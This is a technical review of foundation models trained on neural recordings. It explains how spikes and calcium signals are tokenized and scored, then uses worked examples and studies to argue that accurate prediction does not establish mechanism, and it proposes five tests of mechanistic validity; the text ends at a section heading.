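# Foundation models of brain recordings: prediction, mechanism, and lessons for interpreting AI models

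## How brain recordings become training data, and how predictions are scored

A foundation model is a neural network trained once on a broad body of data and then adapted to many tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind. Since about 2021, neuroscientists have trained foundation models on recordings of brain activity, and these models predict neural activity and behaviour well. It is an open question whether they also explain anything about how neural circuits work. In *From Prediction to Understanding*, Serre and Pavlick (2025) ask whether such models "uncover causal mechanisms, or merely exploit statistical regularities". Researchers who train networks on the internal activity of AI models now face the same question.

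Much depends on what a network is trained to predict, what kind of recording it predicts from, and how its predictions are scored. Published studies differ on all three, but often use the same terms for different choices.

### What the recordings measure

Neurons signal to one another mostly by spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long. An electrode in brain tissue picks up voltage changes from every neuron near it, so researchers have to work out which neuron produced each spike. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) describes the usual method. Software filters out the slow part of the signal, marks the moments when the voltage crosses a threshold, and cuts out the short waveform around each one. It then groups the waveforms by shape, since one neuron's spikes tend to look alike when recorded from a fixed position. Each group becomes a "unit", a presumed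 single neuron. The grouping is imperfect and often needs correction by hand.

Modern probes record hundreds or thousands of units at once, with timing finer than a millisecond. One of the largest collections is the Brainwide Map, for which the International Brain Laboratory consortium recorded from 276 brain regions in 139 mice performing the same decision-making task. *BrainWideBench* (Andre, Mahato and colleagues, 2026) turned it into a benchmark, starting with 610,701 units and keeping the 67,160 (11 per cent) that passed checks on the probe, the firing rate and how cleanly the software had isolated the unit. Either number fairly describes the same recordings, so a paper's neuron count depends on which one it reports. Most datasets are far smaller. Across the ten public datasets collected for *Evaluating Neural Data Tokenizers* (D'Agostino, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026), the median number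 of units ranged from 5 to about 1,000.

Calcium imaging covers more cells. Experimenters use a microscope to film tissue in animals whose neurons carry a fluorescent protein. The protein brightens when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice to model the mouse visual cortex in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. The four mice on which they tested transfer contributed between 8,000 and 10,300 neurons each. Calcium imaging is less precise about timing, because a microscope typically takes between a few and a few tens of frames a second and the glow outlasts the spike by some tenths of a second. A quick burst of spikes therefore appears as a single rise in brightness.

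Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen that follow local activity with a lag of several seconds. The smallest volume in a scan is usually a few millimetres across and holds hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers commonly average these volumes into a few hundred regions. *Large-Scale Foundation Models and AI Systems for Neuroscience* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the time resolution of fMRI as seconds, compared with milliseconds for electrical and magnetic recordings from outside the skull. But fMRI covers the whole human brain without surgery. Two models described as predicting brain activity may therefore predict different things, such as spikes in a mouse and regional blood oxygen in a person.

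### From recordings to tokens

Most brain-recording models use the transformer, the architecture behind language models. A transformer operates on a sequence of tokens, the basic pieces of its input, and each token is converted into a list of numbers. In text, a token is a word or part of one. Brain recordings have no obvious equivalent, so researchers divide them into tokens in several ways.

The most common method, according to D'Agostino and colleagues, is to divide time into short bins, often 20 milliseconds long, and count each neuron's spikes in each bin. This gives a grid with one row per neuron and one column per bin. A token can be a whole column (every neuron's count in that bin), a patch covering a group of neurons over one or more bins, or a single cell. Models in the POYO family don't use this grid. They make each spike a token, which consists of a learned code for the neuron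 and the time it fired. A silent neuron produces no spike tokens, so these models also receive a marker for each recorded neuron, which lets them distinguish neurons that did not fire from neurons that were not in the recording.

The choice of token greatly changes the token count, so a claim about how many tokens a brain model trained on means little without saying how the recordings were tokenized. With 20-millisecond bins, one second of recording from 100 neurons that each fire five times a second becomes 50 column tokens, 5,000 single-cell tokens or 500 spike tokens. Andre and colleagues count 561.5 hours of training recordings from 63,382 well-isolated units as 101 million column tokens, 15.4 billion single-cell tokens or 3.75 billion spike tokens.

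Binning discards the order and timing of spikes within a bin. Spike tokens keep the timing but make very long sequences, so POYO-type models first compress them into a small set of vectors. How well the original spikes can be rebuilt from a tokeniser's output is an unreliable measure of how useful that output is to other networks. D'Agostino and colleagues tested a range of designs and found that tokenisers with near-perfect reconstruction of unseen recordings ranged from highly informative to nearly useless when other networks had to use their output.

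A deeper difference from text is that an individual neuron in one animal has no known counterpart in another. A language model can learn about the word "river" from billions of sentences because the word is the same token in every book. Two mice share brain regions and cell types, but a probe samples different individual cells in each, and the software numbers them arbitrarily, so neuron 17 in one mouse doesn't correspond to neuron 17 in the other. Even within one animal, the set of recorded neurons changes from session to session. A model therefore has to learn nearly everything specific to a neuron from a single recording, which often lasts about an hour.

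Researchers give each neuron or session its own parameters, which convert its activity into a common format for the shared network. Spike-token models learn a unit embedding for each neuron, a list of numbers that describes how the neuron relates to the shared network. The model in *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (Mao, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) starts with only an arbitrary integer for each unit, without its brain region or cell type. Many models that use binned counts have a separate input layer for each session, known as a stitcher, which converts activity from any number of neurons into a vector of fixed length.

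*CalM* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) converts each neuron's calcium trace into tokens from one fixed vocabulary shared across all neurons and animals. But the tokens represent patterns of activity, so two neurons in different mice can produce the same token even if they have different roles in their circuits.

### Training by prediction

In self-supervised training, the training program withholds part of the recording and the network predicts it from the rest, so nobody has to label the data. Researchers use two main versions of this method.

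Masked prediction works as follows for a one-second window of 50 column tokens. The program picks some of the bins and corrupts them. In the Neural Data Transformer, for example, it sets the counts in a chosen bin to zero, replaces them with random values, or leaves them as they were. The network multiplies each column by a learned matrix to get a vector, and adds information about the column's position in time. Then comes attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. From each vector the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v, and it updates token i with a weighted sum of the values of all tokens j:

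new vectorᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √D)

D is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and the weights for each token add up to 1. When the query of a corrupted bin strongly matches the key of another bin, the corrupted bin receives much of that bin's content. After several of these layers, with further processing in between, the readout (the last part of the network) converts the vector at each corrupted bin into an expected spike count λ for every neuron.

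The program compares λ with the true count n using the Poisson loss, λ − n ln λ + ln(n!). This is the negative logarithm of the probability of n spikes when the expected number is λ, and it is smallest when λ equals n. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss and moves on to another window.

Masks can hide neurons as well as time bins. A method called multi-task masking alternates between hiding future bins, scattered neurons, and all the recorded neurons of one brain region. The choice of mask determines which regularities lower the loss. Learning how activity varies smoothly over time helps a model predict hidden bins, while learning which cells tend to fire together helps it predict hidden neurons.

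Next-step prediction uses the same setup, except that the program sets the attention weights on later tokens to zero. At every position, the network predicts the next token using only the tokens up to that point. GPT-style language models are trained this way, as are CalM, on calcium traces, and NDT3, on spikes and behaviour. After training, a researcher can run such a model forward by feeding each prediction back in as input, but errors may accumulate.

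Neither objective includes a term for how cells are connected or for what would happen if someone silenced one. A network learns about these only to the extent that doing so helps it predict the withheld data.

Before researchers can use a trained model on a new animal, they have to record from that animal, because the existing unit embeddings and stitchers were fitted to other neurons. Mao and colleagues describe two ways to adapt the model. The first freezes the shared network and fits only new unit and session embeddings, while the second then adjusts the whole network. For one of their model types, this means fitting fewer than 18,000 parameters with the first method and more than 7.6 million with the second. Wang and colleagues took an intermediate approach. They froze the core of their network, which had been trained on eight mice, and fitted the surrounding parts to each new mouse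 using between 4 and 76 minutes of its responses to video.

A model said to "generalise to new animals" has usually been calibrated on the new animal's own data first. For decoding behaviour, *BrainWideBench* fits each model to the first 40 per cent of a new mouse's trials, uses the next 20 per cent for validation and tests on the final 40 per cent. Some methods can compute an embedding for an unfamiliar neuron directly from its activity, but Andre and colleagues note that current models for decoding behaviour or predicting activity still need calibration.

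### Four tasks that share the word "prediction"

| Task | What the model receives | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in (co-smoothing) | Activity of some neurons | Activity of other neurons at the same moments |
| Forecasting | Past activity | Later activity |
| Encoding | A stimulus, sometimes with behaviour | Activity |
| Decoding | Activity | Behaviour, or the stimulus |

Filling in became a standard test when Pei, Ye and colleagues (2021) made it the main measure in *Neural Latents Benchmark '21*. They wanted a test for any brain area, including areas where nobody knows which outside variables matter, and for any model, regardless of its internal structure. Andre and colleagues hide a fixed 10 per cent of the units in each session and score the predictions for those. Neurons recorded at the same moment share inputs and respond together to changes in the animal's alertness, so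 a model can infer a good deal about the hidden ones from the visible ones.

In forecasting, the model must extrapolate beyond the activity it has seen, and the difficulty depends on how far ahead it predicts. The main text of *BrainWideBench* gives a horizon of 200 milliseconds, but the appendix gives five bins of 20 milliseconds, which is 100 milliseconds. Both are short, and a model that is accurate over either may be of no use over ten seconds.

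An encoding model answers a different question, namely how a neuron responds to what is in front of the animal. The model of Wang and colleagues receives the video, the position of the eye, the size of the pupil and the animal's running, and outputs the activity of each neuron over time. (The vocabulary is unhelpful here. In machine learning an "encoder" is any network part that turns input into an internal code, and the encoder of a spike model therefore often serves for decoding.)

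Decoding predicts in the opposite direction, from neural activity to the mouse's choice, the speed of its paws or the picture on the screen. Brain-computer interfaces rely on it. A good decoder shows that the activity contains information about the behaviour, but not that those neurons produce it.

The label "foundation model" does not indicate which of these tasks a network trained on, or whether its training was self-supervised. Serre and Pavlick say that pretraining is "usually" self-supervised, but there are prominent exceptions. Wang and colleagues trained their model on pairs of stimulus and response. Serre and Pavlick group it with transformers that learn by masked prediction, but Wang and colleagues describe a network of convolutional and recurrent layers, trained from start to finish to output the responses to natural videos. POYO-type models of spikes learned only from behaviour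 labels, such as the velocity of a monkey's hand, until Mao and colleagues added a masked objective. These are legitimate ways to build a reusable model, but they mean that some of the best-known examples did not learn from neural activity alone.

### How researchers score the predictions

The simplest common score is R squared, which compares the model's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the average:

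R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is the observed value, ŷᵢ the prediction and ȳ the mean of the observations. A perfect model scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. Worse models score below zero, although some authors, Andre and colleagues among them, report such values as 0. R squared is the usual score for decoding continuous behaviour such as wheel speed.

For neurons it has a drawback. Show an animal the same film twice and a neuron will respond somewhat differently each time, so even a perfect model of its response to the film would fall short of 1. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that any model could reach given this variation, and divide by it. *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, a study of the eye's output neurons, gives the standard form:

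normalised correlation = correlation between prediction and response / maximum obtainable correlation

A raw correlation of 0.42 with a ceiling of 0.60 gives 0.70.

Researchers estimate the ceiling by repeating each stimulus. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* used 500 test images, each shown to mice ten times. If the stimulus accounts for variance S in a neuron's response and independent trial-to-trial variation accounts for V, the ceiling for an average of N repeats is √(S / (S + V/N)). A ceiling of 0.60 on single trials means that the stimulus drives only 36 per cent of the variance. Averaging ten repeats from the same neuron raises the ceiling to 0.92. A model that scored 0.42 on single trials would then score about 0.65 unchanged, which is why researchers normalise scores.

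Normalised scores can still make a model look better than it is. A paper can report the same result as a raw correlation of 0.42, a normalised correlation of 0.70, about 18 per cent of all variance, or about half of the variance that the stimulus could explain. Researchers also tend to drop neurons with unreliable responses, and the minimodel study kept 14,504 of 29,608. Some of the variation between repeats comes from the animal's own state, so a model that also receives running speed or other neurons' activity can predict part of it, and could exceed a ceiling computed from the stimulus alone.

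Spike counts in short bins are mostly 0 or 1, and correlation suits them poorly. For these, researchers prefer bits per spike, which measures how much more probable the model makes the observed spikes than a baseline that always predicts the neuron's mean rate:

bits per spike = (L_mean − L_model) / (number of spikes × ln 2)

L is the Poisson loss from above, summed over all bins. If a neuron fires 0 spikes in one bin and 2 in the next, the mean-rate baseline predicts 1 in each, and its loss is 1 + (1 − 2 ln 1 + ln 2) = 2 + ln 2. A fitted model that predicts 0.5 and 1.5 has a loss of 0.5 + (1.5 − 2 ln 1.5 + ln 2) = 2 + ln 2 − 2 ln 1.5. The difference is 2 ln 1.5, or about 0.81. Dividing by 2 ln 2, about 1.39, gives a gain of about 0.58 bits per spike. This gain is the base-2 logarithm of 1.5, the ratio of the model's prediction to the baseline's in the bin where both spikes fell.

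A model that predicted exactly 0 and 2 would have gained 1 bit per spike, so the fitted model achieved 58 per cent of the possible gain. This percentage is a common score called the fraction of deviance explained. The fitted model's two predictions have an R squared of 0.75.

Real scores are lower. Of two pretrained models in *BrainWideBench*, multi-task masking did better at filling in (0.46 bits per spike against 0.37), while a version of the Neural Data Transformer did better at forecasting (0.38 against 0.29), so the two tasks need to be kept apart. As fractions of deviance explained, the four results range from 0.13 to 0.19. It would be unfair to compare these fractions with a normalised correlation of 0.70, because a deviance score of 1 would require the model to predict every chance fluctuation in the counts, and these scores have not been divided by a ceiling.

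How researchers divide a recording into training and test data can matter as much as the scoring formula. Neighbouring moments in a recording resemble each other, so a test bin right beside a training bin is easy to predict. For predicting activity, Andre and colleagues first tried a strict split, training on the early part of each session and testing on the last. Scores fell sharply between the middle of the session, which they used for validation, and the end, probably because the probe drifts and the software's assignment of spikes to neurons changes with it. They settled on alternating five-minute blocks with 20-second gaps. Their scores for filling in and forecasting activity therefore measure how well a model predicts activity within minutes of its training data.

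## What a mechanism is, and why an accurate predictor can have the wrong one

Bits per spike, R squared and normalised correlation compare only a model's outputs with a recording, so two models that work in different ways can get the same score. Whether a model has captured how a circuit works is a separate question, and answering it requires a definition of "how a circuit works".

### Parts, activities and interventions

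Philosophers of neuroscience usually explain the brain in terms of mechanisms. In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, write this as a pair (V, f), where V is the entities and their properties and f is the activities through which they change. In a neural circuit the entities are cells, whose properties include their firing rates, and the activities include one cell exciting or inhibiting another.

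In *Trading places*, a March 2026 essay in The Transmitter, Samuel Gershman, who studies learning and decision-making at Harvard, gives the example of a steady gaze. After the command to move the eyes ends, something has to keep the eye muscles under constant tension. The accepted explanation is a group of interconnected neurons whose effects on one another balance, so that their activity stays at the level where the last command left it. This explanation specifies the parts and their connections, and it also implies that weakening the connections should make the eye drift back towards the centre.

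The philosopher James Woodward made consequences of this kind the test of causation. For him, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, where an intervention is a change to X that can affect Y only through X. Explanation therefore runs from cause to effect, while prediction can run either way. Posner and colleagues repeat a classic example, in which the angle of the sun lets one calculate a flagpole's height exactly from the length of its shadow, or the length from the height. Only the height explains the shadow, because sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow but altering the shadow doesn't change the pole.

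In a view now common in machine learning and statistics, a causal explanation is a prediction that stays true under intervention. Gershman gives the example of L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine but can also cause headaches. An algorithm could learn to use headaches to predict which patients' symptoms had improved. It would predict well until somebody gave the patients a painkiller, which would stop the headaches without undoing the improvement. A prediction based on dopamine would still be accurate after the painkiller.

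Gershman accepts that causal claims may have to pass this test, but denies that passing it reveals a mechanism. A model might correctly predict how every dose of L-DOPA changes a patient's symptoms, yet contain nothing that corresponds to a dopamine cell. To find the mechanism, researchers have to measure and manipulate the component processes. A workable definition that draws on both traditions is that a mechanism consists of a system's parts, their connections and their interactions, which produce what the system does and determine what happens when someone changes a part. A model can capture a mechanism without representing every ion channel, if it is right about the parts it does represent.

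### Two networks with the same output

Suppose a recording yields a single number y at each time step, and two small networks, each with two units, are candidate explanations for it.

In network 1 the units have no connection. At each step unit 1 keeps 0.9 of its activity and unit 2 keeps 0.5, and the output is their sum:

x₁ → 0.9x₁,  x₂ → 0.5x₂,  y = x₁ + x₂

In network 2 the decay rates are the same, but unit 2 inhibits unit 1 with a weight of −0.4, and the output is unit 1 alone:

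x₁ → 0.9x₁ − 0.4x₂,  x₂ → 0.5x₂,  y = x₁

If network 1 starts at (1, 1), its output is 1 + 1 = 2, then 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4, then 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06. If network 2 starts at (2, 1), its output is 2, then 0.9 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, then 0.9 × 1.4 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.06. The two outputs stay equal however long the networks run.

Now silence unit 2 at the start by setting it to zero.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 |
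|---|---|---|---|
| Either network, undisturbed | 2 | 1.4 | 1.06 |
| Network 1, unit 2 silenced | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Network 2, unit 2 silenced | 2 | 1.8 | 1.62 |

Silencing unit 2 lowers the output of network 1, because unit 2 was contributing to the sum, but raises the later output of network 2, because unit 2 was suppressing unit 1. The networks also respond differently to stimulation. Adding 1 to unit 2 at the start changes the output of network 1 by +1, +0.5 and +0.25 over the three steps, and that of network 2 by 0, −0.4 and −0.56. Someone who planned a treatment using the wrong network would get the direction of the effect wrong, even though that network had predicted perfectly.

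Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A model's internal structure is identifiable from a given kind of data if those data allow only one answer about it. Here the undisturbed output allows at least two, and in fact it allows infinitely many. Write any linear network of this kind as

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ,  yₜ = C xₜ

where x lists the activities of the units, A holds the decay rates and connections, and C is the readout. Choose any invertible matrix T and describe the network by z = Tx instead. Then

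zₜ₊₁ = T A xₜ = (T A T⁻¹) zₜ,  yₜ = C xₜ = (C T⁻¹) zₜ

Replacing x with Tx, A with TAT⁻¹ and C with CT⁻¹ thus leaves every output unchanged. To get from network 1 to network 2, T adds unit 2's activity to unit 1 and leaves unit 2 alone:

T = [1 1; 0 1],  TAT⁻¹ = [0.9 −0.4; 0 0.5],  CT⁻¹ = [1 0]

(semicolons separate the rows). With 100 hidden units, T has 10,000 entries to choose.

Recording the output for longer or from other starting points does not help distinguish the two networks, because every starting point x of network 1 has a partner Tx in network 2 that produces the same output. Stimuli don't help either if nobody knows where they enter the circuit, since input weights B in network 1 have equivalents TB in network 2. But a change of coordinates preserves the eigenvalues of A, which here are the decay rates 0.9 and 0.5. A good fit to the output can therefore show that the system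 has a slow component and a fast one, but not which cells carry them or whether one cell inhibits another.

In a brain-recording model, the hidden vectors correspond to x and the readout to C. The prediction loss is the same for every choice of T. Nonlinear networks that are flexible enough allow curved changes of coordinates as well as linear ones.

In the example, recording both units removes the ambiguity. Each unit is then its own output, which fixes C, and two successive steps are enough to work out all four entries of A. This does not establish that recording every cell would be enough to identify the mechanism in a real brain.

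### Fitted models compared with a known truth

Researchers can check such a conclusion by simulating a circuit, analysing its activity as if it came from an animal, and comparing the result with the circuit. Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete did this for methods that estimate the connections between neurons from their activity. According to the Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), the estimates are biased in strongly recurrent networks, where neurons feed back heavily onto one another. No amount of data removes the bias, even if the data cover every neuron.

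The usual mistake is to find connections that don't exist. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) explains that this happens when the statistical model differs from the process that generated the activity, which in real brains it always does. Suppose neuron A drives neuron B and B drives neuron C, with no connection from A to C. If B is measured exactly, a regression of C on A and B gives all the weight to B, which "explains away" the correlation between A and C. But suppose A has a variance of 1, B equals A plus independent noise of variance 0.25, C copies B, and B is measured with an error of variance 0.25 that the statistical model ignores. The best linear prediction of C is then half of A plus half of the measured B. The regression therefore gives A and B equal weight, as if A were connected to C as strongly as B is, and more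 data make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

Limited data can also leave an accurate predictor with the wrong mechanism. Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, simulated spikes from a hidden state that moves like a ball in a landscape of hills and valleys, pushed by random kicks. The ball's position sets the firing rate. The shape of the landscape is the scientific hypothesis, since one valley means that activity fluctuates around a single level and two valleys mean that it switches between two. Genkin and Engel used an optimiser to adjust the landscape step by step to make the observed spikes more probable, and scored each version on separate validation data.

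The validation score rose quickly and then stayed nearly flat for a long time. Early on the plateau, the fitted landscape closely matched the true one. As optimisation continued, the fitted landscape gained features that the true one lacked, but these barely affected the score. The overfitted models even generated spike trains with nearly the same basic statistics as the real ones. Choosing the model with the best validation score gave the right landscape on some simulated datasets and a wrong one on others, depending on the noise in the validation sample. When Genkin and Engel supplied fresh data at every step, which imitates an unlimited supply, the optimiser reliably recovered the true landscape. Unlike the two networks above, these models were therefore distinguishable in principle, but the validation score was not sensitive enough to distinguish them with a realistic amount of data.

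"A model can make good predictions about data and still be wrong," Engel said in Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022). Engel came to the problem through a dispute about real neurons. While an animal is making a decision, the firing rate of some neurons, averaged over many trials, climbs gradually. The traditional explanation is that these neurons accumulate evidence. In 2015 a study in *Science* proposed that the rate instead jumps suddenly on each trial, and that the average looks like a ramp because the jumps happen at different times. The analysis favoured jumps, but later work by Chandramouli Chandrasekaran showed that incidental variation in the activity can make this kind of comparison pick the wrong model. Both models could also be wrong, and comparing them only with each other cannot reveal that.

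Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison with known answers so far in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, first released in 2025 as the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*. They trained artificial networks to do tasks such as remembering a signal or steering a simulated arm, generated spikes from the networks' hidden units, and fitted standard neuroscience models to the spikes. Because they had the original networks, they could score two things separately. Rate R² measures how well a fitted model recovers the true firing rates. State R² measures how much of the model's hidden activity can be accounted for by a linear function of the true hidden activity, and it falls when the model has what they call invented features.

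In one task, the original network stored a memory in the timing of an internal oscillation relative to a reference rhythm. Versteeg and colleagues simulated 600 neurons firing at about 2 spikes per second, as in hippocampal recordings, and fitted a widely used recurrent model called LFADS to 500 of them. The hidden activity of LFADS suggested instead that the level of activity carried the memory. With more hidden dimensions, LFADS's Rate R² improved from 0.68 to 0.77 while its State R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. The fall is small, and a State R² of 0.92 would look reassuring on its own, but a researcher choosing between the models by their predictions would have picked the ones that gave a more misleading picture of the memory.

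A model can contain invented features because its readout may not use all of its hidden activity. If we add a third unit to network 1 with a readout weight of zero, the output will not change, whatever the unit does. For real recordings, where the true hidden activity is unknown, Versteeg and colleagues test whether a linear function can reconstruct the model's hidden activity from its predicted firing rates. Hidden activity that is not reflected in the predictions lowers the score. They recommend using the test alongside other diagnostics, since it can miss invented activity that has a tiny effect on the predictions.

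Versteeg and colleagues also describe an error that is hard to rule out in any real brain area, because the area receives signals from elsewhere that the experimenter doesn't record. A model that has to infer those signals can attribute all of the area's activity to them. Its hidden activity may then be accurate even though the model captures nothing about what the area itself does. A result from the arm-steering task suggests how easily this can happen. A simple linear model that had failed on two easier tasks appeared to capture the broad structure of the hidden activity on this one, but much of that structure was already in the true inputs the researchers had supplied, which included the length and speed of each muscle.

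A model that fits the data only approximately can have different time constants from the network that generated the data, unlike exact equivalents such as networks 1 and 2, which share them. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making*, a Princeton thesis, applied the benchmark to networks that count clicks to reach a decision. Some fitted models matched the observed data but did not preserve the characteristic timescales of the networks that generated it.

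### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

These studies used fairly small models built for neuroscience. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about a transformer trained much as language models are, in a domain where everybody agrees on the mechanism. They simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and turned the positions into tokens, with 7,000 possible values for each coordinate. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token, using 10 million sequences (20 billion tokens). Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen reached an R squared above 0.9999.

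Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should easily learn other quantities that depend on the same variables: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. They made 100 small datasets, each pairing orbits with some linear function of those variables, and trained a copy of the network further on each. When the copies extrapolated, they made similar predictions for orbits in very different physical states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly identical states.

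The force of gravity was a more specific test. Newton's law makes it proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program that searches for equations to find the law that best described its predictions. The program found a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave a comparison model the true physical state, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

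The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer, because the comparison model received the planets' masses and the transformer did not. The force on a planet depends on its mass, and its orbit contains almost no information about that mass, since heavy and light planets fall towards the sun at almost the same rate. But a network with the right law and the wrong masses would still have produced forces that weaken with the square of the distance, and three of the five equations don't contain the distance at all. The result also concerns how the network adapts to new tasks, so the network may still contain some trace of the force that further training failed to use.

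Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. They trained networks to predict the next move from lists of moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one. The networks had kept as much of the board as they needed to predict a legal move. Two boards with the same legal moves are equivalent for that purpose, just as networks 1 and 2 are equivalent for predicting y.

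### What narrows the possibilities

A reasonable reply is that these failures reflect weak data and unconstrained models, and that better data and sensible constraints will rule out more candidate mechanisms. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) gives a reply of this kind to the orbit study. It examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and found that it represented space poorly. Each of the 7,000 values of a coordinate had started training with its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring positions were initially as unrelated as distant ones. After training, the best linear map from these lists back to the coordinate had an R squared of only 0.86, and a circular orbit reconstructed with it looked like a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, a network can hardly compute the distance between two bodies, or the force between them, which depends on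 the square of that distance.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave transformers the coordinates as continuous numbers, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up when the networks took their own predictions as input. The networks now predicted orbits by fitting ellipses to them, as Kepler did. When Liu and colleagues then gave the networks only the most recent positions as context, the networks developed internal representations of Newtonian force.

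The physics shows why the context matters. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM Δt² r(t)/|r(t)|³

where r is the position relative to the sun and GM measures the strength of the sun's pull. The last term is the effect of gravity. A network that sees two positions has to compute this term, while one that sees a long stretch of the orbit can work out the ellipse and continue it. On undisturbed orbits both methods succeed. If a passing object knocked the planet off course, the force method would be right again as soon as its two positions came from after the knock, whereas the ellipse method would be trying to fit one curve to two different orbits.

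This is good evidence that a mild constraint can switch the same architecture from one mechanism to the other. It is less encouraging for neuroscience, because Liu and colleagues knew from Newton's laws which constraint to impose. Nobody knows the equivalent for a mouse's cortex, where a short context would often be the wrong choice because unrecorded cells make the recorded activity depend on a longer past. In the two-network example, each network's rule depends on one past step, but the output by itself follows yₜ₊₁ = 1.4yₜ − 0.45yₜ₋₁, which depends on two.

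Other constraints require less prior knowledge. Genkin and Engel used the fact that true features, unlike noise, recur in every sample of data. They fitted landscapes to separate halves of a dataset, compared landscapes of equal complexity, and kept the most complex version on which the two halves still agreed. This method recovered the true landscape from simulated data. On recordings from monkey visual cortex, where activity alternates between strong and weak firing, it produced a landscape with two valleys, which supports real switching between two states.

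A related check is whether different training runs agree. *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) introduced a method called Edwin that recovered highly consistent equations from different random starting points. The equations from another method, SINDy-AE, depended on the starting point, so a researcher could be interpreting an artifact of the random seed. Consistency is necessary for a trustworthy interpretation, but it does not prove that the interpretation is correct. A training procedure biased toward sparse connections would produce network 1 rather than network 2 every time, even when the data came from network 2.

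Perturbations add information that no amount of passive recording contains. Das and Fiete found that even a crude perturbation, such as a simple input that suppresses activity across the network, could reduce the bias in the inferred connections if measurements are taken while the neurons are far from their usual equilibrium. Anatomy can also rule out candidates. An electron microscope image that shows no synapse from unit 2 to unit 1 eliminates network 2 without any recording. In *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026) argue for combining recordings, behaviour, perturbations and anatomy from many laboratories in shared models, so that they all limit the same set of candidates.

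It is uncertain how far this narrows the candidate mechanisms in practice. Gershman notes in The Transmitter that fully understanding a circuit can, in the worst case, require a number of silencing experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets. Real circuits may require far fewer experiments, and researchers rarely need a complete understanding. Still, the reply succeeds only to the extent that experimenters collect information about the parts. Ten times as many hours of the same passive recording would not have distinguished network 1 from network 2.

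### Five tests of a predictive model

These cases suggest five tests for whether a brain-recording model has captured a mechanism. A model can pass some of them and fail others.

1. Prediction in new conditions. The model should predict activity or behaviour for stimuli, tasks or states of the animal that differ in kind from its training data. A failure suggests that the model relied on regularities peculiar to the training set, like the headaches that predicted relief from Parkinson's symptoms. A success rules out many such shortcuts, but networks 1 and 2 agree from every starting point and would both pass.

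2. Match with anatomy. The model's parts and connections should correspond to cell types, brain regions or synapses that anatomists have measured independently. The match counts for most when the model had no access to the anatomy during training, and when simpler information, such as where the cells lie, cannot produce it. Being able to read a neuron's type from its unit embedding is weaker evidence than having the right connections, because cells of different types also fire differently.

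3. Match of internal processing. The steps between the model's input and output should resemble the steps in the brain. Unit 1 goes through 1, 0.9 and 0.81 in network 1 but through 2, 1.4 and 1.06 in network 2, so a recording of that unit would show which network is right. The method of comparison matters a great deal here. Many researchers first look for the linear map that best aligns the model's activity with the brain's. Networks 1 and 2 differ by exactly such a map, and would count as a perfect match.

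4. Correct prediction of interventions. When a researcher changes a part of the model and an experimenter makes the corresponding change in the brain, the effects should agree. This test separates networks 1 and 2 at once, and it bears most directly on mechanism as defined above. Accuracy on passive data is no guarantee of passing. Posner and colleagues point to foundation models of gene activity in single cells, which at predicting the effects of perturbations had not outperformed simpler baselines.

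5. An account short enough for a person to reason with. Someone should be able to state what the model has found and work out its consequences without running it. Brevity is no evidence of truth, since networks 1 and 2 each fit on one line and at most one of them is right, and scientists disagree about whether understanding requires compact theories at all. Park and colleagues believe that scientific models must support it, and give the example of a decision-making circuit with separate excitatory and inhibitory populations. A large black-box model might predict the same decisions more accurately. With the circuit, a researcher can ask how weaker inhibition would change the way evidence accumulates, and can use a wrong answer to find out which part of the proposed mechanism is at fault.

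## Models trained on spikes: what transfers between animals and what does not

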